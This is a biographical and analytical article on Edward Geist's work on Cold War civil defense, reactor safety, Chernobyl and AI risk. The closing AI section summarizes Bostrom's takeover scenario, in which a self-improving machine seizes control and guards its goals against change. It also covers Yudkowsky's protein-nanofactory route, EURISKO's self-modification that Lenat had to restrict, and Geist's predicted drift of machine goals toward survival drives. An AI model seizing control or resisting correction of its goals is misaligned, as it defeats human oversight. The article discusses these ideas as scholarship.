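# Edward Geist: from historian of Cold War civil defense to RAND researcher on AI and nuclear weapons

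## Education, fellowships and the move to RAND

Edward Geist is an American historian of the Soviet Union and a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, where he writes about Russia, nuclear strategy and artificial intelligence. His two books are *Armageddon Insurance* (2019), which compares American and Soviet plans for protecting civilians in a nuclear war, and *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), which is about AI and nuclear weapons. He has also written more than forty RAND reports and papers, many with co-authors.

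Geist's training matters because the debate over AI and nuclear weapons has so little direct evidence to draw on. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so people who argue about how one might start rely on theory, computer models and the history of the Cold War, when officials in Washington and Moscow spent four decades preparing for one. Geist has worked in the archives of both sides, and he tends to ask what governments actually want from a technology. In an NPR interview posted by the Missouri station KBIA as *A New Book Asks if AI Can Cause the Kinds of Nuclear Disasters...* (2023), Scott Simon asked him about films in which computers start nuclear wars. Geist replied that the military is "actually not so eager to replace human decision-makers with machines", though it is very interested in applying AI.

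Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat depends on having weapons left to carry it out, so nuclear powers try to keep a second-strike force of weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate, such as those on submarines and mobile launchers. A disarming first strike destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first. Much of the worry about AI is that it could help find the submarines and launchers, which would make a disarming strike conceivable. Geist, however, argues in his 2023 book that AI could change deterrence a great deal even if those forces stay safe.

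Geist defines civil defense as shelter, evacuation and similar measures "to reduce damage to life and property" from an enemy attack or other disaster, as quoted in a review of *Armageddon Insurance* in the journal *Strategic Visions*. That definition also covers reactor accidents, the subject of his first work at RAND.

### Training as a historian

Geist comes from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the US government built during the Second World War to enrich uranium for the first atomic bombs. He earned a bachelor's degree in history at the College of William & Mary in Virginia. The college's Russian Studies program, which counts him among its alumni, posted news about him in *Geist, Edward (Class of 2006)* (2013).

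He went on to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill for a master's degree and a doctorate in history. Two fellowships took him to Moscow and Kyiv for research, according to *Edward Geist*, a biography that Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) posted when he later worked there. One was a Fulbright-Hays grant, which the US government gives for study abroad, and the other came from American Councils, a nonprofit that runs exchanges with the former Soviet Union. The trips gave him Soviet records on civil defense that no historian had used.

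He received the doctorate in May 2013. The dissertation, *Two Worlds of Civil Defense*, compared how the two superpowers prepared their populations for nuclear war. Geist traced the differences largely to domestic politics. Sources disagree on the period in the subtitle. William & Mary gives it as 1945 to 1991, while a database of history dissertations, RRCHNM's *Edward Moore Geist*, gives the end date as 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis. If the database is right, the book that followed in 2019 added nearly three decades. By the time he reached Stanford, he had also published in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, the *Russian Review* and the *Bulletin of the History of Medicine*.

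### The Stanton year and the reactor papers

Geist went straight from graduate school to RAND, a nonprofit research organization headquartered in Santa Monica, California. In an undated job notice, RAND reported about 1,770 staff and $346 million in annual revenue, and listed government agencies, international organizations and foundations as its sponsors. It studies health and education as well as war, but it became famous in the early Cold War, when RAND analysts such as Albert Wohlstetter worked out much of the reasoning about first and second nuclear strikes.

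Geist joined RAND's Washington office as a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellow for 2013–2014. The fellowship pays for a year of independent research, and in return the fellow produces studies useful to policymakers. Fellows may also spend up to one day a week on projects for RAND's clients. The World Institute for Nuclear Security advertised the 2016 round in *RAND Is Accepting Applications for Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowships*. The stipend for a postdoctoral fellow was $80,000 in that round and is now $110,000.

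Geist was an unusual choice, since most of the 32 Stanton fellows RAND has named since 2010 are political scientists, engineers or physical scientists. Four hold doctorates in history, and he was the first of them. The other two fellows of his year, Christopher Clary and Rebecca Gibbons, were finishing doctorates in political science and international relations.

Frank Stanton, the former president of the broadcaster CBS who created the foundation that funded the fellowships, had worked on civil defense himself. He was responsible for communications on a committee that President Eisenhower convened in 1954 to draw up the first comprehensive plan for the country's survival after a nuclear attack. He later chaired RAND, from 1961 to 1967.

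Geist spent the year on the safety of nuclear power plants rather than on shelters. The topic fits the terms of the program, because the Stanton Foundation's *International and Nuclear Security* includes nuclear energy in its definition of nuclear security insofar as the two are related. His work led to a 23-page RAND paper, *Overcoming Obstacles to Advanced Reactor Technologies* (2015). Its starting point is that an American "nuclear renaissance" had seemed close around 2005 but had not come ten years later, largely because big light-water reactors remained so expensive to build.

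A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its fuel, which is uranium oxide inside zirconium alloy tubes. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. If the cooling water stops flowing, the tubes can overheat and react with steam, which weakens them and releases hydrogen, an explosive gas. A large plant therefore needs elaborate and expensive engineered systems to protect the public from a severe accident. The nuclear renaissance relied on the expectation that standard designs and modular construction would lower the cost, but Geist found that experience had not supported this.

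The natural remedy would be a reactor whose physics demands less protection. Geist reviewed four candidates: small modular light-water reactors, fast reactors cooled by molten metal, gas-cooled modular reactors, and reactors that run on molten salt fuel. He was cautious about all of them, more for institutional reasons than engineering ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American plants, had worked almost entirely with light-water designs and was poorly equipped to judge the safety of anything else. The Department of Energy was supposed to develop new types with industry, but several attempts had cost billions of dollars without producing a prototype. Because of these problems and the uncertain prospects for nuclear power generally, companies did not invest. RAND called this "institutional dysfunction" in its summary of the paper, which a blogger reposted as *RAND Reports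 on Fission Reactor* (2015). Geist had explained civil defense in much the same way, through the interests of the agencies that ran it.

The second reactor study, *Technological Lessons from the Fukushima Dai-Ichi Accident* (Dion-Schwarz, Evans et al., 2016), examines which technologies helped to measure, contain, remove and store the radioactive material released from the plant after the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan. Geist and his six coauthors reviewed the literature and interviewed dozens of experts in Japan and the United States. They wrote the study for RAND's National Defense Research Institute, which serves the Pentagon. Stanton fellows could spend a day a week on client work of this kind, which may be how Geist joined the study.

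Their most useful finding was that officials could not respond fully early in the disaster because they did not know how far the contamination had spread. The team wanted sensors that crews could deploy quickly over large areas, with networks to share the readings in real time. They found that the methods for cleaning land and buildings were adequate but very laborious at Fukushima's scale, and that the problem of large volumes of contaminated water remained unsolved. Because nobody can speed up radioactive decay, thousands of tons of soil and debris have to be stored. Robots needed to climb over obstacles better, survive radiation, and act more on their own because communications bandwidth was limited. Some of the proposals are a little exotic, such as an "exoskeleton" suit that would carry a layer of lead and a supply of filtered air for its wearer.

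The report also discusses Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986. Many techniques that Soviet crews first used there had changed surprisingly little in 25 years. This part is closest to Geist's own field, although all seven authors share credit for the whole report.

### Stanford and the modeling of nuclear war

From RAND, Geist moved to Stanford as a MacArthur Nuclear Security Fellow at CISAC, where he turned his dissertation into a book. He was there by November 6, 2014, when he presented the project at CISAC's seminar *Armageddon Insurance* (2014). In the abstract, which also appears in CISAC's *Nuclear Risk*, he proposed that both superpowers' nuclear policies came out of power struggles between institutions, each "pursuing their own narrow self-interests".

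Another project, mentioned in his Stanford biography, is an early documented link between his historical work and computing. Geist was interested in using simulation and modeling in historical research. He was developing a piece on how the United States and the Soviet Union modeled strategic nuclear exchanges on "qualitatively different technical assumptions", and he wanted to use simulation to explore what that difference might have meant historically.

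A made-up example shows why it could matter. An exchange model calculates how many of each side's weapons an attack would destroy and how many would remain for retaliation. Suppose one side has 1,000 missile silos and the other sends two warheads at each. If planners assume that each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its silo, and that the two succeed or fail independently, about 10 silos survive (a tenth of a tenth of 1,000). If they assume 70 percent, about 90 survive. Two governments with different models could therefore look at the same balance of forces and disagree about whether a first strike would work, or about whether the other side might believe it would.

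No title on RAND's list of Geist's work matches the planned study. The closest are two 2025 reports on ROMANCER, a RAND model for assessing the risk that a nuclear crisis will escalate. By then, he had been interested in simulation for at least a decade.

Geist was still at Stanford in the summer of 2015. On July 30, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published his article attacking the idea of superintelligence, Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The technology site Slashdot linked to the article in *Answering Elon Musk on the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* and called him "Stanford's Edward Moore Geist". He joined RAND's staff later, probably by 2017, when RAND published a report with his name on it about Russian reactions to NATO deployments. His earlier title, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic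 Scientists' undated author note *Edward Geist*, was associate policy analyst. He was a policy researcher by December 2023 and still had that title in April 2025, when he discussed his book on the War on the Rocks podcast episode *The Intersection Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

### Forty-seven titles

In July 2026, RAND's *Edward Geist* page listed 47 publications, starting with the reactor paper. The count below puts each publication under one subject, based on its title. A title that names Russia or AI counts under that subject even if it also concerns nuclear weapons.

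| Years | Russia | AI | Nuclear weapons and deterrence | Nuclear power | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2019–2022 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 23 |
| 2023–2025 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| 2026 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All years | 12 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 12 | 47 |

Russia is the main subject of Geist's publications from 2019 to 2022. Six of the eight titles from 2019 are about it, including studies of Russia's ground forces, its intervention in Syria and the role nuclear weapons might play in deterring it from threatening the Baltic states. Geist had the language and the archival experience for this work, but demand for research on Russia surely mattered too. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and the US National Security Strategy of 2017 stressed competition with rival states. Stephanie Pezard's survey of RAND's research on the subject, *U.S.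 Strategic Competition with Russia* (2022), covered 58 reports.

These reports are a poor guide to Geist's own views. *Extending Russia* (2019), on ways for the United States to compete "from advantageous ground", presents the joint conclusions of Dobbins, Cohen and seven others, including Geist, who is listed fifth.

No title after 2022 names Russia. Nuclear weapons are narrowly the most common subject between 2023 and 2025, now often with China as the opponent. Three volumes from 2024 deal with keeping a war over Taiwan below the nuclear threshold. The lead depends on how the titles are sorted, since the 2023 book on AI and nuclear warfare could count under either subject. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, the 2018 paper that is the first AI title on the list, could also count under either. Other AI titles have little to do with nuclear weapons. Those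 from 2019 and 2021 concern the Defense Department's readiness for AI and the use of machine learning in military command.

All four titles from 2026 are about AI. One covers the ecology of AI risk, and another covers debates over strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The third examines how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots, understand technical policy reports, and the fourth is about how AI could reshape future warfare.

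Geist published two articles on AI before his run of Russia reports began, which is evidence against reading the table as the record of a Russia specialist who took up AI when the money and attention moved there. Both articles appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and come from outside RAND's list. The first was the superintelligence article of 2015. In the second, *It's Already Too Late to Stop the AI Arms Race* (Geist, 2016), he drew on the history of arms control to argue that AI researchers should help to manage the race, since they could no longer prevent it.

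## Armageddon Insurance and the history of civil defense

When Geist wrote those two articles on AI, he was still turning his dissertation, *Two Worlds of Civil Defense*, into his first book. *Armageddon Insurance* came out in January 2019. In it he asks how the United States and the Soviet Union planned to survive a nuclear attack. In the abstract of his 2014 talk at CISAC, he had already rejected the common assumption that neither government tried very hard, because leaders on both sides understood that nuclear war would be suicidal. He argued there that civil defense policy sometimes directly contradicted the two governments' declared strategy.

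Geist tells the American and Soviet stories in parallel, period by period, and bases much of his argument on the comparison. Both countries had to prepare for atomic bombs, then hydrogen bombs, then missiles that left only minutes of warning. If technology alone had determined what civil defense could do, the two programs should have risen and fallen together. Where they diverged, the cause must be a difference between the countries. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union until well into the 1960s, so Soviet planners had to prepare for a heavier attack.

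Geist worked from documents in American, Russian and Ukrainian archives, according to the University of North Carolina Press. Michael Fischer, a graduate student at Temple University who reviewed the book for *Strategic Visions*, wrote that many of its sources are institutional histories by civil defense advocates in the United States and the Soviet Union. These histories warrant some caution, because advocates of a failed program have a motive to blame the politicians who would not pay for it.

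### Two programs, 1945 to 1991

Both countries had large civil defense organizations during the Second World War, but they were ill-suited to nuclear weapons, and neither government built a proper replacement in the late 1940s. Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act in 1950, which left most of the responsibility to states and cities. Soviet civil defense forces began planning for nuclear war only in 1953, the year Stalin died.

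The delay mattered because the early 1950s were the best time to start. Geist titled his chapter on these years "The Window of Survivability". Each side had fairly few atomic bombs, and bombers took hours to arrive, so people who reached a shelter or left the city had a reasonable chance of surviving. Both programs still fell far short of their goals. In Washington, a few well-placed opponents in Congress held funding to a small fraction of what civil defense officials wanted. In Moscow, the Communist Party's top leaders had to approve any assumption about what a nuclear war would be like, according to the abstracts of the book's chapters. Planners could not revise their instructions when the weapons changed, and official secrecy limited what they could tell the public.

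Hydrogen bombs ended the opportunity for civil defense in the mid-1950s. A large one that explodes near the ground throws up radioactive dust, or fallout, which can kill people hundreds of miles downwind. Civil defense officials in Washington and Moscow used this danger to argue for bigger programs, but the argument backfired. President Eisenhower sidestepped the pressure with a reorganization that gave civil defense more duties and much less federal money. In the Soviet Union, skeptics persuaded Nikita Khrushchev to close the whole program at the end of 1959.

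Geist had studied the Soviet side of this period in an earlier article, *Was There a Real "Mineshaft Gap"?*, which the *Journal of Cold War Studies* published in 2012. The title refers to the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general worries that the Soviets will have better mine shafts to hide in. Western analysts had long disagreed over whether the Soviets had built shelters in significant numbers, and some claimed that the program was big enough to upset the nuclear balance. Geist found archival evidence that fully supported neither side, and he summarized it in *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense* (2012), a post on his blog, Sovietologist. Shelter construction took most of the Soviet civil defense budget, and the builders acted on orders from the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. The shelters existed in significant numbers and used a considerable share of scarce resources,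 but they were too few and technically too weak to protect the population from an all-out American attack.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 revived both programs, and for a few years they looked alike. President Kennedy moved civil defense into the Department of Defense and backed a plan to create community fallout shelters in existing buildings. The Soviet government moved its program into the Ministry of Defense and renamed it *Grazhdanskaia oborona* ("civil defense").

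The American and Soviet civil defense programs diverged in the mid-1960s. Congress resisted the shelter program, Kennedy's assassination removed its most important supporter, and funding ran out. In Moscow, Leonid Brezhnev's rise strengthened military interests, which had secured substantial resources for civil defense by the mid-1970s. This is probably the best evidence in the book for a political explanation, because the Soviet government spent heavily while the American government largely gave up, even though the weapons had not become less dangerous to Russians than to Americans.

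### Shelter, evacuation and money

The two governments also differed on whom to shelter and whom to evacuate. The CIA's *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs* (1969) noted that most American programs concentrated on building shelters and that the countries' different emphases made an overall comparison difficult. Soviet planners relied much more on evacuating cities. Leon Gouré's RAND study *Soviet Civil Defense Revisited, 1966-1969* (1969) reported that the Soviet Union had built special shelters only for workers in critical services. Everyone else would go to safety zones chosen in advance, a plan that needed several days' warning.

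Soviet officers described much the same system. Marshal Vasily Chuykov ran Soviet civil defense from 1961 to 1972, and the CIA issued a translation of one of his articles (Chuykov 1976). He wanted working shifts to stay in the cities, with shelters nearby, while the rest of the population dispersed. Planners would choose the dispersal areas based on the size of the weapons they expected the enemy to use on each city, and set the timetable based on the available transport. He also wanted new factories built outside the cities, near their raw materials.

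A comment on Sovietologist (2010), apparently by Geist himself, cites an article he had found in Moscow's Lenin Library that said the Soviet Union was at one stage building four to five million fallout shelter spaces a year. The plan was for all but about 15 percent of city dwellers to leave for these shelters in the days before a war. At that rate of construction, it would take 20 to 25 years to build places for 100 million evacuees. The commenter also doubted that anyone could foresee a nuclear crisis so reliably.

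Western estimates for the whole program varied with the method used. Time's *Russia Shelters on the Other Side*, a story from the early days of the American shelter program, estimated Soviet spending at $500 million a year, about 30 times the American figure, and said Moscow had shelters for more than 30 percent of its people. The story probably dates from Kennedy's shelter drive of 1961. If so, it described the Soviet program as continuous even though Khrushchev had shut it down less than two years before.

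The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense*, a later and more careful estimate, put spending after the mid-1970s at about 470 million rubles a year, or $4.5 billion if the United States had tried to duplicate the program. Analysts called both figures minimums because they could estimate costs for only four elements of the program. The dollar figure comes to nearly ten dollars per ruble, presumably because the analysts priced Soviet labor at American wages. In rubles, the Soviet Union was spending less than two per citizen a year. The program could therefore have looked much more expensive to an American senator than to a Soviet finance official.

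### Each side's misreading of the other

The dollar figures intensified a political fight in Washington. In the 1970s the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and Gouré, among others, charged that Soviet civil defense showed the Kremlin was willing to fight a nuclear war if it saw an advantage. The argument was that if only one side could protect its people, that side could threaten war more credibly.

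The Carter administration first tried to persuade Moscow to negotiate limits on civil defense. When that failed, it revived the American program around "Crisis Relocation Planning", a scheme to evacuate likely target areas before an attack. The Reagan administration kept it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which took on civil defense as well as floods and hurricanes, was created in the same period.

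Geist found that Soviet leaders did not regard civil defense as a usable advantage and grew more skeptical of it throughout the years when Washington was most alarmed. This makes the American effort to copy their strategy look rather sad. His evidence of what Soviet leaders privately thought is a real advance on the Western debate, whose participants had to infer intentions from manuals and construction sites, but it is limited because the Russian government still keeps some of the relevant documents secret.

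### Why Geist thinks both programs failed

Geist concludes in the book that neither American nor Soviet officials ultimately considered their own efforts a success. He attributes the shortcomings to domestic political obstacles "rather than technical, strategic, and budgetary considerations". In the United States, opponents in Congress blocked large-scale funding before the public turned against civil defense, so popular ridicule of shelters was not the original cause. In the Soviet Union, ideology drove the program but also made it hard to believe in. The state promised the victory of socialism, so it had to plan on surviving a nuclear war, but it could not speak frankly about what such a war would do. By 1982 the *New York Times* was reporting sad Russian jokes about the subject.

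The power struggles between institutions that Geist had described at Stanford matter here as much as the ideas, because the civil defense agencies' rivals wanted the same money for other things.

Two parts of Geist's account are open to question, the first being his claim about budgets. Gouré thought the Soviet Union built special shelters only for essential workers because of economic constraints, and Geist himself stresses the limits of Soviet resources in his article on shelters. Geist's judgment deserves more weight because Gouré had no access to the archives, but it is hard to see how cost could have been irrelevant to a plan for sheltering a whole country.

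The other is the line between politics and technology. Khrushchev closed his civil defense program and Eisenhower cut the budget for his after both had learned about fallout. A leader who refuses to pay for shelters because he thinks hydrogen bombs have made them pointless is making a political decision on technical grounds. Geist can reply that both programs had already failed before hydrogen bombs arrived, when the technical case for civil defense was strongest. That reply works well for the early 1950s but less well for the later decades.

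### Chernobyl

Geist wrote a separate article about the Chernobyl disaster, which showed what Soviet civil defense did in a real emergency. *Political Fallout*, published in *Slavic Review* in spring 2015, draws on declassified Ukrainian archives and memoirs. Geist also visited the shelter at the power plant and another nearby in June 2010.

Geist found that the Soviet civil defense organization existed and gave sound advice after the Chernobyl explosion of April 26, 1986. Its officers urged the authorities to tell people about the accident and evacuate them, and protested when the authorities did not. The Communist Party and the KGB, the Soviet security service, worried more about the threat to their own legitimacy than about public health. Buses did not evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the plant, until the afternoon of April 27. Some Western analysts had taken this slow response as proof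 that the famous Soviet program was useless or had never really existed.

Geist's notes to the article suggest that some of the officials' early complacency may have been honest error. The plant's working radiation meters could not read above 1,000 microroentgens an hour, so the KGB reported that the level at the accident site was "up to 1000", when it was about 10,000 times higher. The KGB also reported a maximum of 14 microroentgens an hour in Pripyat that morning, when parts of the town had hundreds of times as much. Officials at Fukushima also lacked good readings early on. But error cannot explain everything. On May 8 the party sent its propagandists a circular that claimed the population was being "promptly and fully informed" and told them to destroy it after reading.

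Soviet civil defense also had first-aid kits containing seven drugs, including potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. Officials seem to have given out only the iodide tablets. Geist suggests that the government may have held back the full kits because they contained morphine and a drug that can cause hallucinations.

After Chernobyl, the Soviet government rebuilt civil defense as a peacetime emergency service. Its Russian successor became a powerful ministry under Sergei Shoigu, who published a history of the organization in 1998 and later became defense minister.

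### How reviewers received the book

The reviews were favorable, and the published criticism concerns the book's scope more than its thesis. Fischer called the argument "efficient and compelling" and valued the return to governments and elites, which many Cold War historians had moved away from. He thought, however, that the available sources kept Geist from fully exploring the parallels in government planning or how civil defense related to popular culture. The book gives most of its attention to the state, although the dissertation's subtitle had begun with "State, Society".

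*The Russian Review* called the book the first comprehensive history of any Cold War civil defense system, and *Slavic Review* reviewed it in 2020. The endorsements on the publisher's page are all positive, and two are from William Potter and Paul Josephson, whose views appear in Geist's Chernobyl article. The article cites Potter as one of the analysts who judged Soviet civil defense by the disaster, and quotes Josephson's view that Soviet planners had never anticipated an accident on that scale. Potter praised the book for its "creative use of previously uncited Soviet sources".

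Geist has since discussed the subject with the Moscow researcher Ivan Kalugin on Crisis Group's *Planning for Nuclear Armageddon* (2021). He has also been a guest on *Civil Defense and Deterrence*, a podcast episode on what defense planners might now learn from the Cold War programs.

### Would better-funded programs have saved many lives?

The book's title implies that civil defense was worth having, and its last chapter is called "Insurance Forgone". Historians can learn from archives why governments decided against it, but not whether it would have worked. Geist seems to accept this. According to Fischer, he thinks the only way to know for sure whether civil defense works is to have a nuclear war. Geist also maintains that there is little historical evidence for the strategic arguments against civil defense. That is fair, but there is equally little historical evidence that it would succeed.

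There is a strong case that more money would have helped people outside the blast zones. Fallout radiation weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, it falls to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold, so a level of 1,000 roentgens an hour at one hour drops to about 10 after two days and about 1 after two weeks. A simple shelter, such as a basement with earth piled against the walls and two weeks of food, could keep a family alive where people in the open would die.

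The aftermath is harder to judge. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* reproduces a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. The analysts noted that two weeks in a cold, damp hole with little food would make many people sick even in peacetime. They called Soviet civil defense "a large question mark" because it would save many lives if it worked well, but nobody outside knew whether it would. It had more than 100,000 full-time staff and compulsory training, so lack of money was not its main problem, but Soviet leaders still lost confidence in it.

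In the cities, civil defense depended almost entirely on timing. In a hypothetical city of one million, 150,000 people have shelter and the rest are supposed to leave. An attack kills half of those in shelters, 80 percent of those caught outside them and nobody who has left. If the evacuation finishes in time, 75,000 people die. If the order never comes, 755,000 die. Doubling the shelter spaces without an evacuation would lower that only to 710,000, so a timely order saves about 15 times as many people as doubling the shelter spaces.

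Soviet leaders might well have withheld an evacuation order. The Office of Technology Assessment listed reasons Moscow might have waited: an evacuation might provoke the American attack it was meant to guard against, catch people on the road when the missiles arrived, or wreck the economy in a crisis that then passed. At Chernobyl, the authorities hesitated for a day and a half before evacuating a single town, even though they faced no enemy and did not risk starting a war.

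## From a critique of superintelligence to research on AI risk

Geist published his first article on AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in July 2015, while he was a fellow at Stanford. The article, *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* (2015), criticized *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book's readers included Elon Musk, who recommended it on Twitter, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and later gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The website Transcend reposted Geist's article in full that August.

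Neither Geist's CISAC biography nor his 2023 NPR interview explains why he took up the subject. The biography lists his interests as nuclear emergencies, Soviet politics and culture, and the history of nuclear power and weapons, and does not mention AI. The article suggests that he took up the subject because he thought the fear of superintelligence was distracting people from dangers they already faced, such as nuclear weapons, and that much simpler AI was about to make those dangers worse.

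Bostrom's argument, as Geist summarizes it, starts with a machine of roughly human intelligence that can improve its own design. Each improved version is better at making the next, so the machine might rise far above human ability within "minutes, hours, or days". It could then gain a decisive advantage and take control of the world. Its goals need not be sensible, because almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. A machine told to maximize the production of paperclips might turn the whole earth into paperclips. Bostrom also expected such a machine to protect its goals from change, so he put most of his hope in giving it the right values before it became powerful.

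Geist called this "a solution that will not work to a problem that probably does not exist". He wrote that the obstacles he described would not prevent human-level AI, but would probably prevent a sudden leap beyond it.

### The case from the history of AI

Geist based his case on what AI researchers had learned from sixty years of failures. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He and Allen Newell of RAND were writing the General Problem Solver, a program that compared the present state of a problem with the goal and applied rules that would reduce the difference. Drew McDermott of Yale later called it "a particularly stupid program for solving puzzles". It could solve logic puzzles and prove geometry theorems, but only if someone had specified the problem completely. Most practical problems are hard because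 nobody has done that, so the program was not much use.

In the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford concluded that almost any method of inference would work, because "the power resides in the knowledge". Geist inferred that a machine could not become superintelligent by refining the way it reasons. He used the same reasoning against a scenario that Bostrom had borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a superintelligence works out how proteins fold, persuades someone to mix a few mail-order proteins, and uses them to build microscopic factories. Geist objected that even a brilliant machine would have to run experiments, and that most of them would fail, as they do for people.

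A machine might instead try to acquire more knowledge. Here Geist relied on results from the 1980s about the formal languages in which programs stored what they knew. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had summarized these results by saying that even very simple languages of this kind were intractable, because in the worst case a program would need exponential time to answer a simple query.

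Computational intractability means that the time needed to solve a problem grows so fast with the problem's size that large cases can't be solved in practice. Suppose a program tries every combination of true and false for a set of statements to see whether any combination meets a list of conditions. With 20 statements there are about a million combinations, and a computer that checks a billion a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. With 60 statements it needs about 36 years, and with 80 about 38 million years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more statements in the same time. Geist concluded that extra processing power and data would always bring diminishing returns.

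The next step in his argument concerns goals and draws on EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. EURISKO could add, change and delete its own concepts, including its rules for finding new rules. Lenat entered it in the national tournament of a wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. He had never played the game, but he typed in the rules and let the program test its ideas in simulated battles. Experienced players laughed at EURISKO's fleet in 1981 and then lost to it. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again with a completely different strategy.

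But most of the program's ideas were stupid, and Lenat had to weed them out. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory. He also had to watch for changes that would damage the program's control rules, and he eventually restricted its ability to modify itself.

Geist argued from this that any machine that grows more intelligent has to invent new concepts and restate its goals in terms of them. No procedure can settle, for every pair of logical statements, whether they mean the same thing, so there is no guarantee that a restated goal will match the original. Geist therefore expected "rapid goal mutation", probably toward some machine equivalent of the drives to survive and reproduce. He thought this would also happen in machines less intelligent than humans.

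This is the weakest part of the article. A machine that lacks a test for every case could still limit itself to changes it can prove harmless. If Geist is right that goals drift, that is bad news, because Bostrom's machine would at least have kept whatever values its builders gave it. Drift would rule out Bostrom's remedy, so any reassurance has to come from Geist's claim that no machine could become that powerful.

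He ended by warning that the AI of the near future could put large numbers of people out of work or upset the military balance, even without any creative thought. His example was a project at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, to build drones that hunt submarines. He wrote that AI could threaten human survival without being smarter than people if it made the weapons of the twentieth century "faster, cheaper, and more deadly".

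### How much intractability rules out

Geist was inconsistent about the strength of his conclusion. He wrote that the obstacles would "likely forestall" a sudden superintelligence, but also that the history of AI suggested it was "a practical impossibility". His arguments support the first claim much better than the second. They do not meet computer science's standard for showing that something is impossible. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson once complained that an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet dismissing the intelligence explosion came nowhere near that standard.

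The main weakness in Geist's argument is that intractability limits people as well. Bostrom conceded that a perfect reasoner, one that makes the best possible use of all its information, would need more computation than any physical machine could provide. Geist thought Bostrom's superintelligences were "uncomfortably close" to that ideal. But a machine can be far from perfect and still far better than any human. For example, no computer can work out every possible chess game, yet a cheap program now easily beats the world champion.

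The worst case may also be rare. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, makes a version of this objection. It argues that complexity theory mostly describes how fully general, deterministic methods behave as problems grow without limit, and that it has nothing practical to teach about the bounds on AI or human ability. That goes a bit too far, because some practical problems are as hard as the theory suggests. Geist knew that many are not, and he quoted a 1993 textbook which says that "intelligence is possible because Nature is kind", though it adds that the kindness has limits.

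### What happened after 2015

Geist granted that neural networks had done remarkable things in machine vision and had learned to play Atari games, but said they had yet to show the kind of reasoning that EURISKO had shown. This was a fair description of the networks of 2015, but he used it to discount the technology, and that judgment has aged badly. In 2024, AI systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI has since proved major theorems. Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem by 1967.

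Many people better placed to judge had the same doubts. Aaronson has written that a decade earlier it was far from obvious that known methods would work so spectacularly well with just faster computers and more data.

The success of these systems supports one part of Geist's account. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which roughly fits Feigenbaum's remark about knowledge. However, recent models give much better answers when they use more computation to reason before replying, so the method of inference matters more than Feigenbaum thought.

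Better methods of inference have also helped with problems like the one about the yes-or-no statements, which computer scientists call satisfiability. Engineers who check chip designs use programs that often settle cases with hundreds of thousands of statements by ruling out huge numbers of combinations at once. This counts against Geist's claim that machines have little to gain from refining the way they reason. It doesn't affect his point about intractability, which concerns the worst case.

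How long satisfiability must take to solve in the worst case depends partly on an open question, P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer is no, as most specialists expect, no algorithm can solve every large case of satisfiability quickly. A no would still not prove the stronger claim in Geist's article, that the time has to grow exponentially.

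The practical difference may be small, because growth that is slower than exponential can still be too fast to be practical. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(n / log₂ n) steps, where n is the number of statements, is subexponential, but 1,000 statements would still take it about 50 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

Mathematicians have proved that no fast general method exists for some of the richer languages used to store knowledge, whether or not P equals NP. So Geist's broad point about intractability still holds, but it is less certain how severe the limits are.

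This does not affect his point about experiments. In the NPR interview that KBIA posted, he explained intractability by saying that a more powerful machine cannot make up for missing knowledge, but strictly speaking these are separate limits. Even an infinitely fast machine could not supply the result of a measurement that nobody had made. Faster algorithms help only when a machine has the measurements but lacks the time to use them all.

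Protein folding, which featured in Yudkowsky's scenario, is a good test. By 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins very accurately, so Bostrom was right to think that a machine might largely solve the problem. But AlphaFold learned from some 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and nobody has since built a nanofactory.

### Managing an arms race

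If AI is dangerous mainly because of its effect on weapons, arms control is an obvious response. In 2015 more than 1,000 AI experts signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Geist replied in his 2016 *Bulletin* article that the problem extended far beyond such weapons, because some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not choose or attack targets. The ban would presumably allow a drone that only follows a submarine and reports its position.

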